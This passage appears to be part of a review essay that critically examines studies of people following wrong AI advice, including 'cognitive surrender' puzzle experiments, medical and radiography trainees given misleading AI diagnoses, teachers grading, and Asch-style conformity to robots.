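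The time limit raised the share of people who followed wrong advice by only about four points, to 80%. This seems to conflict with a pooled analysis of all three studies, in which the time limit tripled the odds of following wrong advice. But that analysis compares people who followed the advice only with those who rejected it and solved the puzzle. Under time pressure, the share who did both fell from 18% to about 6%, while more people rejected the advice and still failed.

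Earlier research on automation is also unclear about the effect of time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites one experiment in which people under time pressure relied on automation more and another in which they relied on it less.

### Payment and feedback

In the third study, Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online. They offered 238 of them 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The 238 rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people who had neither money nor feedback. They also followed the AI's right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they had not become more suspicious of it generally.

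However, the money and feedback also made people much better at the puzzles. On the one puzzle without a chatbot, people given money and feedback had an accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 42.4% for the others. Someone who has worked out the right answer has an obvious reason to reject a wrong one, so the rejection rate would have risen even if people had become no better at defending their right answers.

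Comparing accuracy with and without the chatbot allows for this.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot with the wrong answer | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 28% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 29% |

By this measure, payment and feedback gave no protection. Each estimate could be off by about ten points, so a modest benefit is possible. Still, the doubling of the rejection rate is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems.

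The same people got both the money and the feedback, so the study can't show which mattered. Jones and colleagues found that feedback without payment made students much warier of an adviser with a bad record. Here, feedback may have taught people specifically to distrust the obvious answer, because all seven puzzles had the same catch and the AI's wrong answer was always the obvious one. That lesson would help them spot this AI's mistakes, but it would be little use with a chatbot that makes errors of every kind.

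The better people are at a task, the more accurate a chatbot must be to help them. In the first study, access to the chatbot raised scores by 25 points when it was right and lowered them by 14 when it was wrong. If people always reacted that way, a chatbot would have to be right about 36% of the time to break even. In the third study, people given payment and feedback as reasons to try hard gained 17 points when the chatbot was right and lost 19 when it was wrong, so for them the figure is 53%. This is why a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised average scores in the first study but did not raise them for this group.

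### Who followed the wrong advice

Trust in AI had the strongest link with following wrong advice. In the pooled data, people whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 4.4 times the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correctly overriding it. The odds were lower for people with a higher need for cognition (about 0.46 times) and for people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems (about 0.37 times). Shaw and Nave measured fluid intelligence with a two-minute, 13-question test.

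Participants reported their trust in the chatbot only after the puzzles. Having just copied several of its answers may have led some people to say they trusted it, and people in the feedback group had by then seen which of their answers were wrong. The odds ratio is therefore a poor estimate of how well trust measured beforehand would predict behaviour.

The results for need for cognition and fluid intelligence are hard to interpret for a different reason. People who are clever or like to think solve more of these puzzles alone. They start with more right answers, so they would reject wrong advice more often even if they were no better at keeping any particular right answer. The data don't include initial answers, so we can't tell whether these people were also better at keeping right answers. Jones and colleagues did record initial answers, and found that need for cognition made only a small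 difference to whether students could be persuaded to change them.

People with a higher need for cognition may benefit partly because they consult the chatbot less. In the first study, they opened the chat less often, but once they opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting wrong advice.

### "Cognitive surrender" and the third system

Shaw and Nave observed what they call cognitive surrender, where a person stops working out an answer and adopts the AI's with little or no scrutiny. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a limited task to a tool, such as a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

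Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate, a scheme that Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Shaw and Nave add a System 3 for reasoning done outside the head, by an AI. In their scheme, a person surrenders by glancing at the question, passing it to System 3 and accepting the answer without deliberating.

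This definition is about how a person thinks, but Shaw and Nave apply it by looking at the final answer. When people opened the chat and got wrong advice, they followed it in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. In 19.7%, they rejected the advice and solved the puzzle, which counts as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, they rejected the advice and still got the puzzle wrong.

The labels don't fit every participant. Someone who thought hard, arrived at 10 cents and then found that the AI agreed would count as having surrendered. Someone who dismissed the AI's answer and did all the work alone would count as having offloaded. Shaw and Nave predicted that people who surrender would give shorter justifications for their answers. Measuring those justifications would be a more direct test, but they report only answers, chat use and confidence.

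Shaw and Nave also argue that surrender goes beyond automation bias. They use "automation bias" for particular errors of omission and commission, and "surrender" for a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating. But Mosier and colleagues had already described pilots as relying on the machine *instead of* looking for information themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI's risks, attributes automation bias to people's preference for mental shortcuts and their belief that the machine knows better. Shaw and Nave explain surrender in much the same way.

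Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, object that surrender is ordinary deference, the same thing people do when they accept a doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning. They expect that a confident human adviser giving the same answers would produce much the same results. They also think "System 3" is the wrong name, since a person can only surrender to something outside their own mind. (They have a rival theory to defend, "System 0", in which AI becomes an extension of the user's mind.)

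In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw gives reasons to think AI is different from a human expert. An expert knows one field and is often unavailable, whereas a chatbot is always available, covers every subject and rarely sounds unsure. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues would call this a difference of degree.

Shaw and Nave's studies cannot settle the matter because they did not include a human adviser. The comparison by Jones and colleagues also cannot settle it, because its human advisers had no special knowledge of the subject.

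The third study gave people feedback partly to test the theory. Shaw and Nave reasoned that if people follow the AI because they believe it is accurate, showing them its errors should make them follow it less. People with feedback did follow wrong advice less, as this simpler explanation predicts, although some of the drop came from solving more puzzles. Most of them still followed it, but they had few errors to learn from. If they opened the chat about as often as people in the other studies, they would have seen the AI make only one or two mistakes.

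The studies are good evidence that people follow wrong advice they could easily have checked. Trust in an adviser that is usually right and a dislike of checking would explain this without a third system.

### Losing "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments whose main outcome was whether people would rather give no answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. They asked online participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and counted how often people wrote "I don't know" or left the answer blank.

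The researchers chose details too minor to appear in much online text, so that a language model would tend to make something up. The model, Step 3.5 Flash from the Chinese company StepFun, gave the football team a bright yellow kit, though the real one is white and red. In the first experiment, participants who could put each question to the live model declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people without the AI. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with replies saved from the first one. In the repeat, people declined 3% of the questions with the AI and 44% without it.

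The other three experiments added money for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically next to every question.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
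| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, reminders about the money | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI's answer always on screen | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without money at stake, people with the AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, those with the AI were about two and a half times as confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 against 29.6. The paper's abstract describes confidence as nearly doubling, which fits only the participants with money at stake (73.5 against 37.7).

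### Were these answers that people knew?

Marcoccia and colleagues infer that the AI led people to abandon answers they knew or could have reached. Their comparison of people with and without the AI is sound evidence that right answers disappeared. Accuracy was measured across all six questions, so it couldn't fall merely because people with the AI attempted more of them. It fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it, which means that at least about two thirds of the right answers people would have given without the AI were lost.

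The true loss may be greater, because the saved replies were not all wrong. One of the three replies about the turtle in the animated film *Momo* described it as green, which the scorers accepted. Another reply described the football team's shirts as white with dark blue trim, and "white" was an acceptable answer. Someone who copied every reply would have scored about 6% or 11% on average, depending on how the scorers treated the shirts. The groups with the AI and no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%, about the same as if they had copied every reply.

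The experiments show a large loss of right answers, but it is less clear that people had *known* those answers. Some were probably guesses. Green is a good guess for the color of any turtle. For the vehicle that a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, the scorers accepted "a car", which requires no knowledge of the film. A participant who would have written that, but copied "Fiat 500" from the AI, went from right to wrong by being more specific.

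### What ten cents changed

A right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering paid only if a person was more likely to be right than wrong. People with the AI should have declined nearly every question. In the experiment with reminders about the money, they declined only 8% of the questions and got 16% right, which works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions. People without the AI lost about 3 cents.

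Money helped somewhat, most clearly with accuracy. The AI reduced the number of right answers by between 62% and 73% without money, and by between 41% and 48% with it. Money had a small effect on how often people declined, whether or not the AI was there, and no detectable effect in one of the three experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline more often, and that the AI would weaken this effect.

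This is better evidence of resistance than the rejection rates in Shaw and Nave's third study. Trying harder can help people solve a puzzle, but it can't supply a fact they don't know, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. In two of the three experiments, people without the AI did no better when money was at stake, so the improvement among people with the AI must have come from relying on it less. They asked for its advice less often when they had a choice (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the experiment with reminders) and overruled the advice more often when it was always on screen. Some may have looked the answer up elsewhere, which the researchers did not track, but people without the AI could have done that too.

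Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the sharp drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation because the AI was almost always wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. When the researchers tried the same six questions on three stronger models in July 2026, all three got the car question wrong but often answered the others correctly. With one of them, repeating the chatbot's answer would have been a better policy than declining to answer.

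They did not test whether people would give up "I don't know" as readily for an AI that was usually right. They also did not test whether a wrong answer from a friend or a film website would have the same effect as one from an AI.

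## Health students given wrong diagnoses, and whether experience protects

Medical students have some training in diagnosis, whereas most people have none in trick puzzles or the details of obscure films. These students will also have to overrule bad advice about patients one day. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 medical students 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The students had finished their foundation courses but had not started their main hospital placements. One group of 37 saw only the questions, another also saw correct AI-generated explanations, and a third saw misleading ones.

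According to *Study*, a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026), students got 21% of the questions right with no explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones.

### True premises, wrong diagnosis

The researchers matched the misleading explanations to the correct ones in length and format. Many of the misleading ones started from accurate statements and drew a false conclusion. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument that can go wrong in this way. A patient's heart tracing shows ST elevation, meaning one segment of the line sits higher than normal. ST elevation is a sign that the heart muscle is short of blood, which suggests a heart attack. Each statement is medically sound, but the argument leaves out pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart that can produce a similar tracing.

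A student who looks up each statement in the explanation will find it in a textbook. To catch the mistake, the student has to think of the diagnosis that the explanation leaves out, which is hard for someone who has seen few patients.

The students in the trial had few right answers that misleading explanations could turn into wrong ones. A score of 21% is about five questions out of 25, which is about what guessing would produce if each question had five options. Their wrong answers also look like guesses. In the group with no explanations, 25% of the wrong answers were the option that the misleading explanations supported, the share expected if students had spread their wrong answers evenly over four wrong options.

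| Answer chosen | No explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The right option | 21% | 9% |
| The wrong option that the explanation promoted | 20% | 64% |
| Another wrong option | 59% | 27% |

The misleading explanations reduced right answers by 57% and choices of the other wrong options by 54%. Students therefore left the right option about as readily as any other, which makes sense if most of their right answers were lucky guesses. The trial is strong evidence that a plausible explanation can steer novices, but much weaker evidence about whether they would give up a diagnosis they had worked out.

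Some explanations were far more persuasive than others. On the questions where explanations worked best, 82% of students who saw one chose the promoted option, compared with 18% of those who didn't. On the questions where they worked less well, the figures were 42% and 23%.

The students followed misleading explanations 64% of the time but chose the right answer only 23% of the time when the explanation was correct. This is odd, because students who can't tell a good explanation from a bad one should follow both about equally often, and these students' scores had far more room to rise than to fall. The two kinds of explanation may have differed in more than accuracy, such as in how plainly they pointed to one option. Teng and colleagues conclude that for students like these, the harm from AI falsehoods is greater than the benefit of correct guidance. That conclusion depends on correct explanations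 having shown no benefit here, and other experiments with health trainees have found large gains from correct advice.

Correct and misleading explanations both made students more confident. On a three-point scale, average confidence was 1.42 without an explanation, 1.90 with a correct one and 1.92 with a misleading one. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those who saw misleading explanations were about equally confident either way, so they could no longer use low confidence to spot a mistake.

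An AI can also make learners more confident without changing their answers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but their classification changed in only 9.7%. No group reread the images without the AI, so part of the increase may come from taking a second look.

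*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares the trial by Teng and colleagues with a more encouraging survey. The survey followed 372 senior medical students who used AI tools for a year on hospital placements, supervised by experienced clinicians. Students who used the tools more later reported higher AI literacy, which was associated with higher self-reported critical thinking. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision and active work on real cases may explain the difference. But self-reports can't show whether those students would have kept a correct diagnosis when an AI disagreed.

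### When students had already made a diagnosis

Khanna and colleagues recorded what students thought before they saw the AI's advice. They asked 257 fourth- to sixth-year students at a Chinese medical school to choose among five treatments for each of 15 patients. Each student divided 100 points among the options, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o and then divided the points again. Students earned more money for more accurate answers. They had averaged 61.7% on similar questions, and GPT-4o was right on 73.4%.

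Students who first chose the right treatment ended with an average of 35.7 points on it when the AI chose a wrong one. If the AI also gave an explanation, the average was 21.3, barely more than the 20 points that someone with no idea would put there. These averages show that students who had favoured the right treatment could end up with very little belief in it, but they do not give a harmful switch rate.

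Much of that movement was reasonable. By the earlier formula, adapted to five options, a student with a 61.7% record who disagrees with an AI that has a 73.4% record should put about 31 points on their own answer. The students who saw only a recommendation ended close to that figure, while those who also saw an explanation went well past it. (The right figure for these students is probably somewhat higher than 31, because people tend to be surer, with good reason, on the questions they get right.)

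Correct advice also helped a great deal. Students who had started with the wrong treatment ended with an average of 74.6 points on the right one when the AI recommended it, and 88.4 when the AI also gave an explanation.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that was more like a lesson. Second-year medical students attended a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, then diagnosed a case in a web application. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. They also rated how much the AI had influenced their reasoning. Of the 185 students, 65 improved their score, 26 got a lower score and 94 stayed the same.

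Hayden and colleagues looked for automation bias in students' ratings of the AI's influence. Students whose scores got worse and students whose scores improved both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose scores did not change. The researchers concluded that students could not reliably tell helpful from harmful influence, which they describe as consistent with automation bias.

The ratings are weak evidence for that conclusion because students were asked how much the AI mattered. A student who changed a ranking because of the chatbot could accurately report that it was influential without knowing whether the new ranking was better.

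The change in scores is more informative, but it isn't a harmful switch rate either. Some of the 26 may have misunderstood good advice, or scored lower while still ranking the correct diagnosis first. The students with the lowest initial scores gained the most, but they also had the most room to improve, and some would probably have done better on a second attempt without the chatbot.

*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* found that gains outnumbered losses by a similar margin among inexperienced hospital residents. The AI led them to correct a wrong initial diagnosis for 4.1% of patients and to reject a correct one for 1.5%. They were right about 87% of the time on their own, so they rejected very few of their correct diagnoses.

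### Radiography students and qualified radiographers

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant read three X-ray examinations of arms and hands, chosen at random from a set of 21. They first decided whether each image showed anything abnormal. They then saw a heatmap of the areas the AI had relied on and, at the end of the examination, the AI's verdict with its percentage confidence. The AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

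| | Accuracy before the AI | Accuracy after all AI feedback | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 57.3% | +13.0 |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 65.2% | +14.7 |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 |

Judging by these group averages, wrong feedback cost the students at least 16% of their right answers and the radiographers at least 6%.

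Before any feedback, both groups did better on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. Based on these averages, the students' own reading would have been right in about 44% of their disagreements with the AI, and the radiographers' in about 51%. Always switching to the AI's answer would have helped the students slightly and made almost no difference to the radiographers.

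The radiographers seem to have used the AI more selectively. They said its verdict changed their minds 19.3% of the time, compared with 32.7% for the students, yet they gained about as much as the students when it was right. By the end of the study, average trust in the AI had fallen from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers.

The difference in accuracy is too small to rely on, though. The final figures for cases where the AI was wrong come from 53 readings by students and 39 by radiographers, so the gap of about five points between the groups' losses in accuracy is equivalent to about three student readings. The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly under any condition.

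The comparison over time is also imperfect, because participants gave their first answers one image at a time and their final ones after seeing the whole examination. The extra information probably improved the final answers, which would make the AI look more helpful when it was right and less harmful when it was wrong. Nearly half of the participants viewed the X-rays on a phone or tablet, which may help explain why even qualified staff started at 57%.

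### Better checking or greater self-confidence

Experience could help people keep a correct answer because it makes them better at checking advice. A radiographer who knows what a normal wrist looks like can see when the AI has marked a healthy bone. Experience could also make people more confident, and so less willing to take anyone's advice.

Better checking should reduce harmful switches but not helpful ones, because someone who can spot bad advice can usually recognise good advice too. Greater self-confidence should reduce both kinds of switch. The radiographers' results fit the checking explanation, though the numbers are small: radiographers lost less than the students from bad advice and gained no less from good advice.

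Experienced people may also start with more right answers. Shaw and Nave's results for fluid intelligence have the same problem. To rule this out, a study would need to record participants' answers before they see the AI's, or at least include a group that works without the AI.

In the much-cited 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. For each one, they showed a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting mammograms, and presented it as the work of an AI. The suggestions were right on the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong on 12 of the other 40.

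| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares different mammograms from the same session, and the radiologists read all of them with a suggestion. Some inexperienced readers would have misread the 12 mammograms even without one, and correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column. The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore does not mean that these readers abandoned three quarters of their correct readings.

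Even so, very experienced readers were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, and about equally often when it was right. This could be because experienced readers checked the suggestions better, or because they would have read more cases correctly without any suggestion. In the second case, the correct suggestions could have raised the inexperienced readers to the same level.

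Another mammography study recorded where radiologists looked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the typical radiologist's detection rate for cancer fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was none. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. They may have had the skill to catch the AI's mistakes but not looked closely enough to use it.

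In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI support for doctors, Sánchez (2026) classes evidence from single studies or weak designs as a "signal" rather than a demonstrated effect. He classes the evidence that relying on AI can impair doctors' performance as a signal. That evidence includes the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and a trial in which erroneous chatbot advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

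A larger comparison, led by Orson Xu of Columbia University, appeared in August 2026. Nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with the help of AI. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that when the AI explained itself in plain language, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% if it was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong.

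The physicians had a different task, however. Zewe explains in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople decided whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians listed possible diagnoses. A physician can add the AI's wrong suggestion to the list and still keep the right diagnosis, whereas a layperson who accepts a wrong verdict on a mole has to give up the right one. The task format may therefore explain some of the physicians' resilience.

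On the same diagnostic task, the medical students in the study deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did. Xu's explanation is that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's reasoning against their training, while a less experienced person may use that reasoning to form an opinion.

The people who deferred most did worst at the task on their own. They may have been unable to check the advice, but by the earlier formula they also had the best reason to defer.

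### Tutors who were no better on their own

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared people with different professional backgrounds but similar skill at the task. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited from Prolific to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. "Good job", for example, counts as weak praise because it does not mention the student's effort. After a short training module, everyone judged 20 examples without an AI and then 80 with an AI that was right 80% of the time.

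Without the AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the others 71.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Chen and colleagues report average over-reliance of 66.0% for the tutors and 74.4% for the others, and average under-reliance of 19.5% for the tutors and 13.1% for the others. These averages include the examples that people judged without the AI. Excluding those examples raises over-reliance to about 70% and 80%, and lowers under-reliance to about 18% and 11%.

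Even these figures include mistakes that people would have made on their own. Comparing people's accuracy with and without the AI shows how much difference the advice made.

| | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tutors, on examples the AI got wrong | 48% | 30% |
| Others, on examples the AI got wrong | 46% | 20% |
| Tutors, on examples the AI got right | 75% | 82% |
| Others, on examples the AI got right | 78% | 89% |

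When the AI's advice was wrong, the tutors lost at least 37% of the correct judgements they would otherwise have made, and the others lost at least 56%. When the advice was right, the tutors made about 28% fewer mistakes and the others about 52% fewer. The tutors resisted the AI more than the others did whether it was right or wrong, as the self-confidence explanation predicts. They also had no extra skill that could have helped them check its advice.

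Despite their caution, the tutors were right about 72% of the time overall when using the AI, compared with 75% to 76% for the others. Anyone who had copied every AI suggestion would have scored 80%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors were sceptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise, but the experiment did not measure confidence. The tutors were also much younger (average age 22, compared with 39), so age or familiarity with chatbots could explain their resistance instead. The results do rule out better checking as the main reason.

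Khanna and colleagues come closer to separating ability from certainty, because they grouped their medical students by both. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation to its recommendation lowered the accuracy of able but unsure students by 12.4 points, so ability did not protect students who doubted themselves. Accuracy fell by only about 2.5 points among weaker students who were sure of themselves, based on the paper's ratio of benefit to harm.

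That does not show that certainty protected the weaker students. They started with fewer right answers, so they had fewer to lose to a misleading explanation. The figures also cover only the extra effect of an explanation, and the AI's recommendation alone could have affected the two groups differently.

### Teachers and an unfair grade

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made a grade as easy to check as they could. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with five answers, a list showing which were correct, and an existing grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. Others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers attributed the existing grade at random to an AI or a human colleague, then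 asked the teachers to give their own.

When teachers were shown a grade that was too harsh, their own grades missed the fair one by an average of 1.38 points if the grade shown was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the grade shown was too lenient, the average error was 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

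Most of the error had nothing to do with the AI label, which only made it somewhat worse. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points from the fair grade, and teachers given a colleague's harsh grade still ended up nearly half that far away on average. Some teachers may also have departed from the fair grade on purpose, since several commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when they grade.

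The researchers say teachers deferred more to harsh AI grades mainly because they believed the AI was competent. But the teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague for both harsh and lenient grades, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the grader to fit the grade they had chosen.

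Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology clearly deferred more to a harsh grade from an AI than to one from a colleague. The effect was small and uncertain among older teachers and those less confident with technology, but some of the differences between groups could be due to chance. Confidence with technology is different from confidence in grading, so this result does not contradict the idea that self-confidence helps people resist advice.

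Years of teaching made no detectable difference to the effect of the AI label. This is unsurprising if experience helps mainly by making people better at checking, because every teacher could work out the fair grade from the list. If it helps by making people more confident, veterans might have been expected to resist the AI more than newer teachers did. But the experiment compared teachers' responses to an AI with their responses to a colleague, so it would not have detected greater resistance among veterans who were equally hard to sway by either.

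## Group pressure from robots and from several AIs

In most of these experiments, one person faced one adviser. Solomon Asch's line experiments of the 1950s put one person against a whole group.

In Asch's experiment, a participant sits with several other people and compares a line with three others, one of which is the same length. Each person in turn says aloud which line matches. The other people are confederates, who work for the researcher and pretend to be participants. On 12 of the 18 trials, called the critical trials, the confederates all name the same wrong line, and most or all of them answer before the participant.

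*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) describes Asch's first report, in which participants gave in to the group on 32% of critical trials. A quarter of them never gave in. Asch did not ask for an initial answer, but people who do the task alone almost never make a mistake, so nearly everyone who named the group's line gave up a correct answer. The 32% is therefore close to a harmful switch rate.

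The result has held up well. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) cite an analysis of 44 close replications in which the average rate was 25%. In their own version, with Swiss students and five confederates, the rate was 33%, ranging from 10% to 47% between trials.

When one confederate named the correct line, conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5%, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026). Vollmer and colleagues note that a dissenter reduces conformity even by naming a different wrong line. This dissenter doesn't support the right answer, but the participant no longer has to be the only one who disagrees.

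### Two reasons to go along

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard first separated informational conformity (trusting the group) from normative conformity (not wanting to stand out). The distinction matters for learners because a pupil who goes along to avoid embarrassment still knows the right answer and can use it in the examination, unlike a pupil the group has convinced.

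Researchers can tell the motives apart by letting people answer in private. Asch's participants tended to resist the group when they wrote their answers down, which suggests that many had conformed for appearances. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* cites similar results with young children. Four-year-olds conformed more when they spoke aloud than when they pointed in private. In another experiment, children named the wrong line after a group of adults had done so, but they relied on what they saw when they needed the longest line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit.

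Another test is to pay people for correct answers. Those who want to be right should rely on their own eyes when a task is easy and on the group when it is hard. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues that found this pattern. A chance to win $20 roughly halved conformity on an easy task, to 15%, and increased it on a difficult one. However, the groups were small, and other studies of payment have produced conflicting results. When Franzen and Mader paid one Swiss franc per correct answer, conformity fell only from 33% to 25%.

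### Robots in place of the group

Vollmer and colleagues randomly assigned 60 adults to do Asch's task alone, with three human confederates or with three Nao robots acting as confederates. The humanoid robots were 58 centimetres tall and named Snap, Crackle and Pop. They looked at the screen before answering and sometimes turned to look at the participant.

The human confederates clearly lowered the adults' accuracy on critical trials. The robots did not, and if anything the adults did slightly better with them. With only 20 adults in each group, the study could have missed a small effect from the robots, but the results rule out one as large as the effect from the humans.

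The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, either alone or with the robots. The children scored 87% alone and 75% with the robots, according to the University of Plymouth, where the team ran the experiment. They therefore gave about one-seventh fewer correct answers with the robots. Accuracy fell only on the critical trials, so the robots were not simply a distraction, and 74% of the children's wrong answers on those trials matched the robots'.

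Vollmer and colleagues call this normative conformity because they considered the right answer obvious. But the children made mistakes about 13% of the time even when alone, and a child who is unsure might reasonably think that three robots see better. The children gave no private answers, so the experiment can't show whether they believed the robots or only went along with them. They may also have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots to their school.

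The study didn't test children with human confederates, so it doesn't show whether robots sway children less than classmates do. An earlier experiment with classmates found conformity in 85% of children aged three to five and 42% of those aged six to eight. That suggests classmates have more influence, though the two studies may have used different methods and counted conformity differently.

It is also unclear why the adults resisted. In Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018), Vollmer suggests that the robots' size may have mattered, and that children may be more likely to see robots this small as equals. An earlier experiment by Brandstetter and colleagues also found that adults conformed to people but not to four Nao robots, even when the lines were hard to judge.

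Other experiments have found that adults do conform to robots. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) reviews this work and cites a study in which normative influence was stronger from people, while informational influence was about the same from people, robots and computers. This would explain why adults ignore robots on an easy line task, where a robot's answer gives them no new information, but may follow machines on questions they find hard.

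### Teenagers and a robot with an argument

González-Oliveras and colleagues tested an age group between Vollmer's children and adults. They had 22 Swedish upper secondary pupils (average age 16.5) solve a geometry problem with a talking robot head. The pupils had recently studied everything the problem required. After they had solved the first two parts together, the robot asked how to find the angle Y from the angle a. All the pupils produced evidence for the right solution, Y = 2a. The robot then said that Y = 4a and defended this with up to six arguments.

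Fourteen of the 22 pupils ended on the robot's answer, three immediately and 11 after a debate, while the other eight resisted. The harmful switch rate was about 64%, if pupils who produced evidence for the right solution count as having reached it. With so few pupils, the true rate for others like them could be anywhere from about 43% to 80%. The pupils were also volunteers from a single class, and 19 were boys.

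Each pupil argued with a single robot, so there was no group pressure, and the researchers tried to keep social pressure low. They introduced the robot as a fellow learner, gave it a neutral voice and left out appeals to authority or to what other pupils had answered. Uncertainty and trust in the robot's information appeared to rise together in the pupils who gave way, which fits informational conformity. But the pupils told the robot their final choice aloud, so some may have agreed to end the argument.

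### Whether children prefer a robot to a person

In related studies, young children choose between two informants, usually after seeing how accurate each one is. Baumann, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *People Do Not Always Know Best*, offered Canadian preschoolers a competent robot and an incompetent human. Huang (2023), in *Preschoolers and competent robot*, reports that five-year-olds preferred to learn from the robot, while three-year-olds had no preference. The results were similar with a robot shaped like a truck, so the five-year-olds were not simply responding to a human-like face.

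In Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026), *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, the informants gestured instead of speaking. Three-year-olds noticed which informant was accurate but hesitated to side with a robot over a person. Five-year-olds sided with the accurate robot.

The evidence is mixed on whether children prefer to learn from a person or a robot when both have been equally accurate. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a person and a robot naming objects. The children favoured whichever had named familiar objects correctly, but leaned towards the robot when both had been correct. When both informants had been wrong, younger preschoolers accepted new information more readily from the person than from the robot, according to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*.

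By about five, then, children can give more weight to an informant's past accuracy than to whether it is a machine. These tasks made accuracy easy to judge because the informants first named things the children already knew. The children then chose between names for unfamiliar objects, so they had no answer of their own to give up. A pupil who asks a chatbot about new material usually can't check its accuracy this way.

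### One AI, three AIs or five

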